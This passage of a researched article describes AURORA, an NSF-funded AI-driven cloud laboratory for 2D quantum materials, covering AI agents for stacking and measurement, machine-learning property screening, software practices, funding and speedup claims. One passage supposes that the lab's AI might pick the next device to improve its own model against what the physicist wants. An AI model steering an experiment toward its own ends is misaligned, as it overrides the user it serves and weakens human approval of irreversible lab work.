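| Trace the materials | 0 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Design a device from given outlines | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Do the whole job | 1 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Total | 13 of 54 (24.1%) | 44 of 54 (81.5%) |

The main obstacle was reading the images. Across six combinations of models and ordinary tools, misread or misaligned images caused 193 of 250 failures. With QlayBot, the agent only has to mark a few points inside each flake. A vision program then proposes outlines, and the agent uses its knowledge of how people assembled the stack to pick the right ones.

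The comparison somewhat favours QlayBot, which took about five times as long and cost seven times as much per task. Its score also combined results from repeated runs, while the ordinary setup's score came from a single run. A pass means the drawing fits the stack and connects the right parts, which doesn't guarantee a working device. In three of QlayBot's ten failures, its own checks approved a layout that the independent test rejected. Etching can't be undone, so a person should probably still approve each layout before a laboratory cuts into a stack that took days to make.

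In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) tested the measurement stage at the University of Delaware. They loaded devices made of molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor, into a dilution refrigerator and gave an AI agent brief requests, including one to find the energy difference between electrons of opposite spin in a single layer.

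The agent first found the gate voltages at which the device conducted. It then varied the voltage and magnetic field and looked for regular oscillations in the resistance, which depend on how many electrons occupy each energy band. After a finer scan and a Hall measurement, it calculated a difference of 13 thousandths of an electronvolt. At each step, a second agent analysed the data and chose whether to continue, repeat the measurement or stop. A program that the agents couldn't change limited the voltages, magnetic fields and temperatures.

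On a poorer device, the oscillations were unclear. The agent scanned the field at two voltages, still found nothing reliable, skipped the remaining measurements and reported that result. Stopping early can save a lot of time, because the longest series of measurements takes six days.

Both agents followed a plan that experts had prepared. Bauer and colleagues write that people must develop such a plan with the AI for each new type of 2D device and rehearse it on existing data. A laboratory searching for new materials will often have no such data. The plans should still be useful for routine checks, such as whether a device conducts at all, and these checks could take up much of a refrigerator's time.

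### Screening stacks by computer

Before anyone builds a stack, a computer can estimate some of its properties. The standard method is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates how electrons are distributed in a material. DFT is slow, so researchers train faster models on DFT results.

*Property Prediction of Stacked Bilayer Materials* (Vuong, Van and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, developed mainly at the University of Arkansas. It predicts the band gap of a two-layer stack from the structure and known properties of each layer and from how the layers are arranged. A prediction takes half a second, compared with about 4.9 hours for a DFT calculation. A set of 1,000 crystals contains 499,500 possible pairs of different materials. Predicting the band gap for one arrangement of each pair would take less than three days with the model and about 280 years with DFT on one processor.

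For stacks of two different materials, the predictions differed from the DFT values by 0.13 electronvolts on average, which is accurate enough to sort the stacks roughly into metals, semiconductors and insulators. But the data contained only 336 such stacks, made from 38 single layers, and the team split the data by stack, so the same layers could appear in both training and testing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict the properties of crystals absent from its training data.

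For stacks of two identical layers, the team did test the model on unseen crystals, and the average error was again 0.13. But the band gap of such a stack is usually close to that of the single layer, which the team supplied as an input. Without that input, the error rose to 0.35. The model also seems to be of little use for choosing a twist angle, because removing the angle from the inputs for mixed stacks raised the error only from 0.13 to 0.14.

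Vuong and colleagues plan to look for arrangements with new properties in later work. Neither Luu nor Churchill co-wrote the paper, and it doesn't describe the model as part of AURORA. AURORA could still use a similar model to rule out unsuitable stacks, such as those whose intended insulating layer would conduct electricity.

Calculations are harder for twisted stacks because each repeat of the moiré pattern can contain thousands of atoms. *Machine learning assisted high throughput prediction of moiré materials* (2025) describes a simpler method, based on the fact that any small patch of a twisted stack looks much like an untwisted pair with one layer shifted sideways. The researchers trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how easily electrons hop between the layers. From those estimates, they calculated the number of electron states at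 each energy for any twist angle. A tall, narrow peak in that number can indicate a flat band. The resulting list also ranks the materials by how hard they are to peel, which matters to a laboratory like MonArk.

*High-throughput discovery of moiré homobilayers guided by topology and energetics* (2025) covers one large class of twisted semiconductor pairs and gives a simplified model of each as a starting point for better calculations. The paper is meant to guide experimenters, and results like these would give AURORA a much better starting list than random combinations would. But calculations of ideal crystals leave out the bubbles, trapped dirt and uneven twists that occur in real stacks and often ruin devices.

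### Why materials are harder than recipes

Yang and colleagues' robot needed 30 trials to tune four settings for one crystal. If each series of cold measurements took six days, one refrigerator could complete about 60 a year, or roughly 240 over AURORA's four years. That is fewer than the 336 mixed stacks in the Arkansas data, which were already too few to represent thousands of crystals. Quick tests and several devices per cooldown would raise the number, but not to the millions of examples engineers use to train image-recognition models.

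Results also vary less smoothly across materials than across settings. Peeling slightly faster usually gives a similar result, and a Gaussian process relies on this. But replacing one element with its neighbour in the periodic table can greatly change a material's properties. For example, tungsten diselenide is a semiconductor, but bulk tungsten ditelluride conducts much like a metal.

A search that relies on gradual change can fail even when the variable is a simple number, such as the twist angle. Graphene's magic angle works within about 0.2° either way, so the useful window is 0.4° wide in a range of about 30°. Ten angles chosen at random would have only a 13% chance of including one in that window. After ten misses, a model that assumed smooth changes could predict with some confidence that twisted graphene is uninteresting. Experimenters knew where to look because theorists had calculated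 the magic angle in 2011, seven years before anyone reported superconductivity there. A search across new stacks will probably need similar help from theory.

The aim is also less clear than it is for flakes. A laboratory looking for better qubits could maximize the relaxation time, but it would have to build and test a qubit for every data point. An electrical test on a simpler device is quicker, but it may not predict how the qubit behaves. A laboratory looking for unknown states of matter can't define success in advance. If it rewards only known signs of superconductivity, its software could miss an unfamiliar state.

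Models are least reliable for new materials, which are far from their training data. Ranking candidates by predicted value makes this worse, since many of the top 100 out of half a million stacks will be there only because the model overestimated them. Bayesian optimization can account for uncertainty, but only if the uncertainty estimates are reasonable. In the flake example, if the standard deviation for setting B were 0.5 instead of 1.0, its expected improvement would fall from 0.31 to 0.12, and A would be the better choice. With an unfamiliar crystal, researchers may not know which standard deviation is right.

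Failed devices are also hard to interpret, because the fault could be in the material or in the assembly. Suppose a stack has a 10% chance of being useful, a useful stack always works in a sound device, and the laboratory builds sound devices 53% of the time, as in the earlier four-layer example. After one failure, the chance that the stack is useful falls to about 5%. If only one device in 20 is sound, as in some studies of flat bands that used hand-built devices, the chance falls only to 9.5%, so the laboratory has used up a device and learned almost nothing about the material.

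More reliable robots would therefore help the AI as well as the people waiting for samples, and better records would help too. The University of Utah says that AURORA's datasets will be designed to train AI. If they link each measurement to photographs of the stack, its moiré map and the history of its flakes, software could learn to tell a badly assembled stack from a bad material. The datasets would also have to include failures, which physicists seldom publish.

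## How will researchers elsewhere run experiments, and what is tested in Arkansas?

Much of the data for AURORA's AI should come from researchers who send experiments over the internet to robots in Salt Lake City. The Fayetteville laboratory will build and debug new instruments and control software before the Utah site adopts them. Neither university has announced an opening date, a fee or a call for users. NSF's *Test Bed* (2025), the call for proposals that AURORA answered, requires each laboratory to select and train its new users.

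### Fork, validate, merge

The University of Utah calls the arrangement "Fork-Validate-Merge", after a common way of changing software. A programmer first makes a separate copy of a shared program, called a fork, and changes that, so her mistakes can't affect people who use the original. She then runs automatic tests, and a colleague usually reads the new code. If the code passes, they merge it, adding the changes to the original. If they find a fault later, they can go back to the old version within minutes.

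In AURORA, Salt Lake City will have the stable version and Fayetteville will be the "development sandbox". If Khoa Luu's group wrote a better flake detector, for example, they could run it on a microscope in Fayetteville for a few weeks, compare its choices with a person's, and send the code to Utah once the detector made few mistakes. Users in Utah would keep using the old detector until then.

Another laboratory in the same NSF programme has a similar plan. Rutgers School of Engineering in New Jersey will test software and robotic procedures before the University of California, Santa Barbara, introduces them at its laboratory for polymers and other soft materials. Adam Gormley, who leads the Rutgers work, says this will avoid downtime for users in California.

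However, MonArk's Fayetteville laboratory already makes and measures devices that outside users design, according to Davari Dolatabadi and colleagues. Frequent changes to its machines could delay those users' orders. The university hasn't explained how the laboratory will divide its time between the orders and AURORA's tests.

### Why a robot is harder to copy than a program

Two peeling machines with the same settings may produce different flakes. Davari and colleagues expect laboratories with "similarly capable instruments" to be able to reproduce one another's results from recorded settings, but the Stanford tests suggested that humidity, dirt and the tape also affect the results. Gloveboxes should remove the difference between Utah's dry air and Arkansas's humid air, but not differences between batches of tape.

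Some software also depends on the hardware it is used with. A flake detector that works with one microscope may fail with another, so even an exact copy of the code might need adjusting in Utah.

Tests take longer too. Suppose engineers in Fayetteville try a new stamp that should raise the success rate from 90% to 95% per layer. For a four-layer stack, that means an increase from 65.6% to 81.5%. The number of stacks they need to build with each stamp is roughly:

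n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates for the whole stack. The factor 7.84 gives the engineers an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the stamps are equally good. They would need to make about 120 stacks with each stamp. At the Chinese robot's pace of two hours a stack, all 240 would take 20 days of continuous work, whereas a programmer can often run hundreds of automated tests in a few minutes.

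The Utah team would then have to build or buy the same part, calibrate it and test it again. Running one recipe at both sites, with crystals from the same batch, would be a sensible final check. If AURORA also published detailed plans, other laboratories could build copies of its machines. The NSF expects some users to want this, since it lists people who test a procedure remotely before reproducing the whole setup in their own laboratories. Davari and colleagues praise a Japanese team for documenting its stacking robot's mechanical parts, control software and databases, and another group for publishing a full parts list for a cheap peeling machine.

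### What CloudLab can contribute

CloudLab opened in December 2014 for computer scientists who wanted to experiment on data-centre equipment itself. *The Design and Operation of CloudLab* (Duplyakin, Ricci and colleagues, 2019) describes its first four years, when nearly 4,000 people ran more than 79,000 experiments on about 2,250 servers and other machines, most of them in Utah, South Carolina and Wisconsin. The number of users has since grown about fivefold. Rob Ricci, a co-author, is now AURORA's data lead.

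A CloudLab user describes an experiment in a "profile", which lists the machines it needs and the software to load on them. CloudLab finds free machines that match and sets them up. Other people can use the same profile to repeat the experiment on the same type of hardware. An AURORA profile could list the crystals, their order, the twist angles, the electrical contacts and the measurements.

CloudLab also detects impossible requests early. Users were frustrated to learn only after finishing a design that no available machines could run it, so the team added a check that runs in the browser while users are still designing. It compares the design with tables of allowed combinations, such as which operating systems run on which servers. A design passes only if it matches at least one entry in every table, and the page greys out choices that would fail. A similar check for AURORA could rule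 out a stack that needs an unavailable crystal or too many wires.

Duplyakin and colleagues write that CloudLab also tries to keep scarce machines free for the people who need them, and withdraws any server that performs differently from others of its type. Both practices would suit a robotic laboratory. AURORA could, for example, take a microscope or hot plate out of service when its readings drift.

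Neither university has said which parts of CloudLab the AURORA project will reuse, and some will need major changes. CloudLab can reload a server's software and lend the machine to someone else, but a robot can't restore a torn flake. CloudLab has hundreds of servers of some types, while the directory for the Fayetteville laboratory lists one dilution refrigerator. Most CloudLab users work interactively, changing their code and trying again, while a person who orders a quantum device will probably submit the job and wait days.

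### One request from Little Rock

In the University of Arkansas announcement, Luu gives the example of a future user in Little Rock or Fort Smith who lacks the equipment for an experiment on quantum materials. Suppose a physicist in Little Rock wants to measure twisted graphene at the magic angle and requests the four-layer stack of graphene and hBN described earlier. The table separates the steps the universities have described from guesses based on CloudLab or the NSF's rules.

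| Step | What would happen | Described or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a stack | The physicist designs the experiment with help from AI | Described |
| Check feasibility | Software checks the crystals in stock and the limits of the machines | Inferred |
| Wait for a turn | The job joins a queue | Inferred |
| Make the device | Machines peel, stack and add contacts | Described |
| Measure it | The device goes into a refrigerator for electrical tests | Described |
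| Get the data | AURORA archives the results, and the physicist downloads them | Archive described, download inferred |
| Choose the next device | AI models use the results to decide what to build | Described |

The physicist's device would probably be made in Utah, even though Fayetteville is in the physicist's own state. Churchill says researchers across the country will use the production system in Utah, and the SCI Institute's *University of Utah Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven "Cloud Laboratories"* also describes remote control of the Utah robots. One reason may be that the NSF defines each laboratory in the programme as a site at one physical location.

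The NSF suggests using a "digital twin" for the feasibility check, a software model of the laboratory where a user can try a procedure before running it on real machines. The software might look for a graphene monolayer large enough to cut in two, since both layers of the twisted pair should come from one flake. It might also check that the refrigerator has enough free wires for the device's contacts.

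The wait is harder to predict. Taylor Sparks, AURORA's director, said a rural community college student could get to use a robot as quickly as a Utah professor who works near it. That is plausible for peeling, which takes the Stanford machine less than an hour and a half per wafer, but less so for cold measurements, which can occupy a refrigerator for days. Outsiders would also get only part of the refrigerator's time. The NSF requires laboratories to set aside some instrument and staff time for new users in the third and fourth years, but lets them decide how much.

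Some of the work can't be done over the internet. If the physicist had grown a new crystal, someone would have to mail it to Utah for a technician to load. The universities haven't explained whether users can keep their devices, or whether a user must approve the AI's choice of the next device. Approval matters because the AI might choose the device that most improves its model, while the physicist might want a second copy of the first device to check the result.

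### Is it one click?

The NSF's rules require several steps before a user can start a job. Once approved, a user could start a standard job much as Luu described for his Little Rock user: "With one click on the website, they can access the infrastructure."

Each laboratory must hold recruitment workshops, choose new users through a review and require them to attend training. The NSF expects first-time users to have laboratory experience and to be working on a significant scientific problem. The rules also allow access through a course, which is a more likely route for a community college student. Utah plans workshops and online bootcamps, and will recruit from regional universities, community colleges and minority-serving institutions.

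The rules also require that users be able to program their own experiments through open interfaces, which are published sets of commands that let one program control another. Someone who wants an unusual measurement could then write the code for it, or have an AI model write it, without waiting for staff to add the measurement to a menu. The Rutgers group has developed three connected programs that will turn a scientist's goal into a procedure, run the instruments and analyse the results. Utah and Arkansas have not yet described AURORA's interface.

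Staff must be available to help users design experiments, fix problems during a run and publish the data afterward. This help is probably more important than a simple website, because a newcomer may not know that a flake is too small for the contacts she wants, or that a strange signal comes from a bad wire.

The NSF also sets deadlines. AURORA's exact start date isn't public, but the Rice University laboratory in the same programme started on 1 August 2026. If AURORA started then too, its deadlines would be:

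| Stage | NSF deadline | Date for AURORA |
|---|---|---|
| First release to users (alpha) | 1 year | August 2027 |
| Complete runs of the project's own experiments (beta) | 1.5 years | February 2028 |
| Reliable service, ready for "friendly" users from outside the project | 2 years | August 2028 |
| New users from the workshops | Years 3 and 4 | August 2028 to July 2030 |

A laboratory may admit new users earlier if its equipment is fully operational. Otherwise, the physicist in Little Rock may have to wait until the second half of 2028. In the meantime, she could ask MonArk to make the device. Outside researchers can already order materials and devices from it, according to the University of Arkansas profile of Churchill.

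The cost to users is also unknown. CloudLab is free for academic research and teaching, according to the NSF, and AURORA might be too. But the directory entry *MonArk NSF Quantum Foundry* lists vouchers "to cover facility costs" for some users, which suggests that the Fayetteville laboratory charges at least some users. The NSF also requires a plan for keeping each laboratory running after its award ends, so even if access is free at first, AURORA may need to charge fees after 2030.

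### Safeguards on remote use

The NSF requires applicants to explain how they will control access, vet users and their experiments, and deal with threats to research security. They must also monitor use of the equipment. AURORA's plan for this isn't public.

Utah says AI agents, as well as scientists, will be able to design and run experiments, so checking people's identities won't be enough. A trained, honest user's agent could still send a bad command, such as one that presses a stamp through a chip or warms a refrigerator while someone else's device is inside. Fixed limits like those in the Delaware experiments would help, especially if AURORA applied them to every command, whether from a person or an AI.

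### Logging every parameter

Utah says AURORA will log "every parameter", which should help explain why supposedly identical devices often behave differently. For example, suppose two qubits made from the same recipe have relaxation times of 55 and 20 microseconds. A researcher's notes might list the same temperature and twist angle for both, while a machine's log might also show that the second stack spent ten minutes longer on the hot plate.

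That difference would be only a clue, because the logs will contain many others. If a team compared good and bad devices on 200 recorded settings, about ten would appear to matter by chance at the usual 5% threshold. To test the suspected setting, the team would need to make new devices that differed only in that setting. Robots are well suited to this because they can hold the other settings nearly constant.

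A machine also can't log what it has no sensor for. It can easily record temperature, speed and humidity, but not a thin film of dirt on a chip. Comparing results from two sites could help reveal such gaps. If Fayetteville and Salt Lake City followed the same recipe and their logs matched but their devices differed, the cause would probably be something neither site had recorded.

The NSF requires every experiment to produce a detailed report of its methods, quality checks and analysis, so that others can audit and repeat the work. Rutgers says the Santa Barbara laboratory will also keep data on failures and routine trials. Utah hasn't explicitly promised this, but a log of every parameter should include failed devices unless someone removes their records.

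Such thorough records may worry some users. CloudLab's staff collect only rough measures of activity inside an experiment, such as processor load, which they use when deciding whether to extend it. AURORA's logs would contain the full design of each device. The NSF wants laboratories in the programme to share all their data, including experimental results, with one another from the beginning. AURORA could reasonably let users keep their designs private until they publish or apply for a patent, but it hasn't announced a policy.

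### The industry partners

Privacy is especially important for companies, which the NSF wants among the users. AURORA has four industry partners: Atomic Sandwiches, nOhm Devices, NTS Innovations and the Southwest Advanced Prototyping Hub, a microelectronics consortium led by Arizona State University. The universities haven't explained what each partner will contribute or receive.

Atomic Sandwiches, the MonArk spinout in Bentonville, is the closest to the Arkansas work. NSF's *I-Corps* programme, which helps researchers investigate possible markets, gave the University of Arkansas $50,000 to study the commercial potential of robot-made 2D layers and stacks. Churchill led the project from July 2025 to June 2026. The award record doesn't mention Atomic Sandwiches, so it is unclear whether the project led to the company or supported it.

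Churchill is AURORA's industry lead and an associate director of the foundry that produced the company. His university profile doesn't list a role in the company. Even so, AURORA should publish how it will allocate machine time and early access to data among its partners, so that other small companies know whether they can compete on equal terms.

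## Why is the NSF paying for a network of such laboratories?

The NSF wants the network to give more researchers access to expensive equipment, run experiments that other laboratories can repeat, and produce large, consistent datasets for training AI. In 2025 it planned to fund at most six laboratories, and in 2026 it funded 20. It hasn't explained the increase, but the most likely reason is the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in science that the Trump administration launched between the plan and the awards. The main objection is that the NSF is building the network while awarding far fewer ordinary research grants.

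### From six laboratories to twenty

Plans for such a network predate the current administration. The NSF held workshops on cloud and self-driving laboratories in October 2023 and January 2024, and a national biotechnology commission set up by Congress also recommended a network. In July 2025 the NSF invited proposals for four to six laboratories, which would share $100 million. When announcing the call, it linked the programme to the White House's AI Action Plan and said the money depended on what Congress approves in future annual budgets.

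In July 2026 the NSF announced 20 awards totaling $380 million. The average award of $19 million is close to the $20 million maximum in the original call, so the program grew by adding laboratories rather than by making each one bigger.

The Genesis Mission may explain the growth. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, four days after the deadline for proposals, and the NSF now calls the laboratories a core part of its contribution. Good applications may have helped too, since the University of Utah describes the pool as highly competitive. The AI Action Plan doesn't explain the growth, because the NSF was already citing it when it planned for six laboratories.

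Paying in yearly instalments also made 20 laboratories easier to afford at first. If the other grants follow the same pattern as Rice University's, the network's first year costs about $95 million, slightly less than the NSF had planned to spend on the entire smaller programme. The remaining $285 million has to come from later budgets.

The NSF's $400 million figure includes money from the Astera Institute, a philanthropy that experiments with how people fund and publish science. The NSF puts Astera's contribution at "upwards of" $20 million, while Rice describes it as "up to" that amount. Astera will help the laboratories agree on common formats for their data and for the records of how they made and measured each sample. It also wants them to publish their results and the underlying data faster.

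That would average about $1 million per laboratory, but it is unclear how much AURORA will receive. Utah's plan to log every parameter fits Astera's aims well, though rapid publication may suit Utah's industry users less.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission aims to double the pace of scientific discovery within a decade, according to Agarwal's article *AI-Driven Autonomous Labs?* for the Association of American Universities. The Department of Energy leads the mission, and other agencies contribute. One of the mission's stated challenges is to achieve "AI-driven autonomous laboratories", and the NSF's network falls under that challenge.

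Brian Stone, the NSF chief of staff who is performing the director's duties, listed the agency's other contributions in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, including over $80 million for scientific data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets that AI can use. The cloud laboratories are by far the largest item on his list.

Being part of the mission doesn't guarantee funding. APS News (2026) reported that the Energy Department's 2027 budget request left out the American Science Cloud, which the department calls the "cornerstone" of the mission's platform.

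### Why a network?

Douglas Densmore, who directs one of the other 19 laboratories, argues for a network in an article from Boston University (2026). If laboratories in California and New York each work in their own way, he says, neither can easily build on the other's results. With a standard platform, a study could also move from one laboratory to another as it needed different equipment. For quantum materials, this could mean growing a crystal in one state and mailing it to another for measurement.

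NSF officials have compared the programme to two of the agency's earlier successes. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the directorate that runs it, cited NSFNET, the computer network that helped lead to the modern internet. *NSF Test Bed*, a presentation for applicants by Baru and Vadati, uses the early supercomputer centres as its example. Some researchers there used a whole machine for one very demanding problem, while others shared it to run many small ones. Baru and Vadati expected cloud laboratories to offer both kinds of use.

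Both comparisons are reasonable arguments for sharing, but laboratory equipment is less flexible than a computer. A robot that peels crystals can't switch to growing bacteria, which is one reason the NSF needs many specialized laboratories.

### The terms of the award

Several of the NSF's rules help explain AURORA's design:

| NSF rule | What it means for AURORA |
|---|---|
| Only existing shared facilities, or laboratories with similar capabilities, may apply | MonArk's robots and CloudLab gave Utah something to build on |
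| No money for buildings or utilities | The award can pay for staff, instruments, supplies, software and computing |
| At most $5 million a year for four years | Utah received the $20 million maximum |
| The NSF releases funds one year at a time | Later payments depend on progress and on the NSF's budget |
| One institution leads and pays its partners through subawards | Arkansas receives its share from Utah |
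| Applicants must plan for operation after the award | AURORA needs other income by about 2030 |

The award is a cooperative agreement, which gives the NSF a larger role than an ordinary grant does. Applicants propose their own measures of success, including how efficiently their instruments run, and the NSF can add others. The laboratories and NSF staff then agree on what each stage of the project must achieve. AURORA's measures aren't public, so outsiders can't yet tell what would put a payment at risk.

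Any instrument that a laboratory buys entirely with programme money must be fully available to the programme. If the award covers only part of the price, the laboratory must share the instrument in the same proportion. Arkansas therefore can't use the subaward to buy a microscope and reserve it for its own students. If the university paid half the price from other funds, it could keep half of the microscope's time.

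The NSF also allowed each person to take a leading role in only one proposal, though a university could be a partner in several. Hugh Churchill, for example, couldn't have been a senior member of both AURORA and a rival bid. The University of Utah, which leads AURORA, also joined another team.

### Peeled flakes and grown films

At least three of the other laboratories also work on thin materials for electronics or quantum devices. Their awards and AURORA's total about $79 million, a fifth of the programme, although some of that money is for other materials. Penn State received the NSF award for one of the three, LATTICE. Rice University's *Accelerating discovery* and Purdue University's *Purdue secures $19M from NSF to develop AI-driven programmable labs* describe the other two.

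| Laboratory | Award | Materials | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (Utah) | $20 million | Flakes and stacks of 2D materials | Peeling, stacking, making devices and measuring them near absolute zero |
| LATTICE (Penn State) | $20 million | Thin films for semiconductor and quantum technologies | Growing and measuring films |
| READINESS (Rice) | $19.9 million | 2D materials, oxide semiconductors and diamond films | Automated growth, planned with a digital twin |
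| ICoN-PCL (Purdue) | $19 million | 2D materials for electronics, and materials for extreme conditions | Developing materials together with the processes and devices that use them |

To grow a film, a machine typically passes gases over a hot wafer, where they react and leave a thin crystal. Researchers have to find the right temperature, pressure, gas flow and chemical composition for each material, and Rice points out that even small changes can affect the result. Under the right conditions, the film can cover a whole wafer. Peeling doesn't require finding these conditions, but it yields only small flakes.

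The two methods complement each other. AURORA could find a promising stack, Penn State or Rice could learn to grow its layers, and Purdue could test the grown version in electronics. A lab that grows a new film could also send pieces to AURORA to be measured at very low temperatures.

Such a handover wouldn't always succeed. A grown layer may have more defects than a flake of the same crystal, so an effect that appears in a stack of peeled flakes could disappear in a grown one. None of the universities has announced a joint project of this kind. However, the NSF requires laboratories in the same field to collaborate, and Penn State lists Utah as one of its partners.

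The other three overlap more. Rice, Penn State and Purdue all plan to make thin materials for electronics, and Rice and Purdue are both building digital twins and AI agents that recommend experiments. Some repetition is useful, because running one recipe in two places is the best test of whether it is reproducible. Repeating the software work is harder to justify. Models trained on gas flows won't help a robot press a stamp onto a flake, but all four laboratories need ways to queue jobs, check users' requests and store results. If each writes its own, the NSF will pay for similar software four times.

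### Fewer grants for individual researchers

The NSF announced the network during a steep fall in its ordinary grants. With less than a month of the 2026 fiscal year left, the number of new grants for materials research was more than 40% below the 2021–24 average, according to Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*. Physics grants were down about 13%. Congress had cut the NSF's budget by only 3%, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026), so the smaller budget alone doesn't explain the fall.

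Critics mostly object to other programmes. Zhang cites a report in *Nature* that the White House was withholding $1 billion of the NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges. *Science* reported on a separate $1.5 billion initiative, X-Labs, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. Julia Phillips, a former member of the NSF's governing board, objected to the cuts in basic research and to the initiative's focus on applications.

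It is unclear whether the cloud laboratories draw on the withheld $1 billion. They are part of the same shift toward fewer, larger projects, but they are too small to explain much of the fall in new grants. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s reporting, puts the expected number of new grants for the year at about 6,100, which is 46%, or about 5,200 grants, below the 2021–24 average. If an ordinary grant were worth $500,000 in total, the network's entire $380 million would pay for 760 grants, or about 15% of one year's shortfall.

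The NSF replies that larger, longer awards reduce paperwork for researchers. Republicans on the House Science Committee say the total funding the agency has issued is "very commensurate" with earlier years. They could be right even though the number of new grants has fallen, because the NSF has changed how it pays. It used to pay many grants in yearly instalments, but Wen reports that it now pays most new ones in full at the start and is also paying off older ones early.

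Suppose an agency has $9 million a year and awards three-year grants of $900,000 each. If it pays in yearly instalments, it can start ten grants every year. In the year it switches to paying up front, it still owes $6 million on earlier grants, so it can start only three. It can start six the next year and ten again the year after. This part of the fall in new grants should be temporary. The cloud laboratories are an exception to the new approach because they are paid yearly.

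In August 2026 the NSF also opened 12 funding calls worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research, and in September Stone (2026) wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that the agency was "redoubling" its commitment to such work. But Zhang found that in its calls for 2027, the NSF plans to award over 30% fewer grants in materials research than in earlier years, which doesn't suggest a quick recovery.

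This matters for AURORA as well as for the researchers who miss out. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that ordinary grants mainly pay junior researchers. A physicist with free access to a robot still needs a student or postdoc to design the experiment and interpret the results. If the NSF keeps funding fewer materials researchers, there could be too few people able to use its shared laboratories.

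### Four years of yearly decisions

The network also depends on budgets that Congress sets each year. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the administration requested about $4 billion for the NSF, excluding a separate sum for an Antarctic ship. That is $4.8 billion less than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). At $95 million a year, the cloud laboratories would take up about 2.4% of the requested budget, compared with 1.1% in 2026.

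The request would cut funding for the directorate that runs the programme by 43%, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026). Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, also notes that in January 2026 Congress rejected a proposed 57% cut to the NSF. FYI reported that by late August the House Appropriations Committee had approved its 2027 bill, but the Senate's committee hadn't released its proposal.

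AURORA is probably safer from cuts than an ordinary materials grant. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists autonomous experimentation among the work the agency will support for the Genesis Mission, even with the overall cut. That protection could weaken under a later administration with different priorities, and AURORA will probably run into 2030, after the next presidential election.

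Arkansas faces an additional risk because its money passes through Utah. If the NSF cut one year's payment by 20% and Utah spread the cut evenly, Arkansas would lose about $170,000. A laboratory can delay buying an instrument, but if it has to lay off an engineer, it may lose the only person who knows how to repair a particular robot.

### After the grant ends

Shared facilities can close or decline when their founding grants run out, so when the NSF chose the winners, a key criterion was whether each laboratory could stay funded after the award.

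The two historical examples the NSF uses for comparison had different outcomes. Commercial networks took over from NSFNET in 1995, so the agency could stop paying for it, but supercomputer centres still rely heavily on public money. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* describes user numbers and hardware costs rising faster than public investment in research computing.

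AURORA seems closer to a supercomputer centre, because its machines will need repairs, helium and skilled staff for as long as they run. Fees that covered all of this would probably be too high for most academic users. If AURORA cost $2.5 million a year to run, half its current annual funding, and one refrigerator completed 60 long series of measurements in that year, each series would have to bring in about $42,000 to cover the full cost. Shorter tests, several devices per cooldown and sales of flakes or stacks would lower that figure, but a small college would still struggle to pay.

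Boston University's automated biology laboratory is a more encouraging example. It opened in 2018, long before the NSF award, and the university used it to run 6,000 COVID tests a day during the pandemic. AURORA has less routine work available, since few customers currently need stacks of atom-thin crystals. It will probably need continued support from the universities, a new federal grant or a company willing to pay for regular access.

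## Will it cut months of work to hours?

Automation has already cut some individual steps from weeks to hours, and AURORA will probably do the same for others. A whole experiment, from choosing a stack to measuring it near absolute zero, is still likely to take at least several days. Other self-driving laboratories mostly report smaller gains than Khoa Luu expects. In the best-known case, the robots finished their work in 17 days, but chemists argued for two years about what they had made.

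### What Luu and Churchill claimed

In the University of Arkansas announcement, Luu says a procedure used to take months and "now it will take hours or minutes." He doesn't name the procedure, and the announcement gives no measurements. Just before the quotation, it mentions both robots that make 2D materials and AI that identifies promising ones, so he could mean either.

Two months is about 1,460 hours, so finishing in five hours would be about 290 times faster, and finishing in half an hour about 2,900 times faster. Hugh Churchill makes a more modest claim about work that MonArk already does. According to the University of Arkansas profile of him, automation makes some steps nearly 100 times faster, but the profile doesn't specify which steps or include any timings.

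Single steps can speed up that much. Based on figures from Davari and colleagues, the Chicago robot stacks layers roughly 120 times faster than a person could, although the manual time is an estimate and the robot's ready-cut tiles are easier to handle than peeled flakes. The Arkansas model predicts band gaps about 35,000 times faster than the standard calculation.

Peeling has improved much less. Stanford's machine is at best about three times as fast as a person.

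### One fast step in a slow project

In an imaginary 12-week project, a student spends 4 weeks making a stack and 8 weeks patterning, cooling and measuring it and analysing the data. If a robot makes the stack 100 times faster, those 4 weeks become about 7 hours. But the project still takes just over 8 weeks, so it is only about 1.5 times faster overall, and a robot that made the stack instantly would do barely any better.

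Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the improved step, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. With f = 1/3 and s = 100, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.667 + 0.003), or about 1.5.

Once s is large, the result depends almost entirely on f. Churchill says in the university profile that the big challenge in testing quantum devices is the time it takes to make them, which suggests a larger f than in this example. If making the device took 10 of the 12 weeks, and robots did all of that work 100 times faster, the project would take 2.1 weeks, a 5.7-fold speedup. Neither he nor Luu has published a breakdown of the time spent on MonArk's projects, which would be more useful for judging their claims than the speed of any one machine.

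Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026), who build self-driving laboratories at the University of British Columbia, also warn in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* that a single long step keeps the overall acceleration low. Among their examples, a machine called ARES, which grows carbon nanotubes and measures them during growth, increased the number of experiments per unit of time by up to 100 times. Their own AdaCarbon system, which makes, characterizes and tests electrodes, was 3 times faster than manual work. AURORA resembles AdaCarbon more than ARES because each device has to pass through several different machines.

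#### Many samples at once

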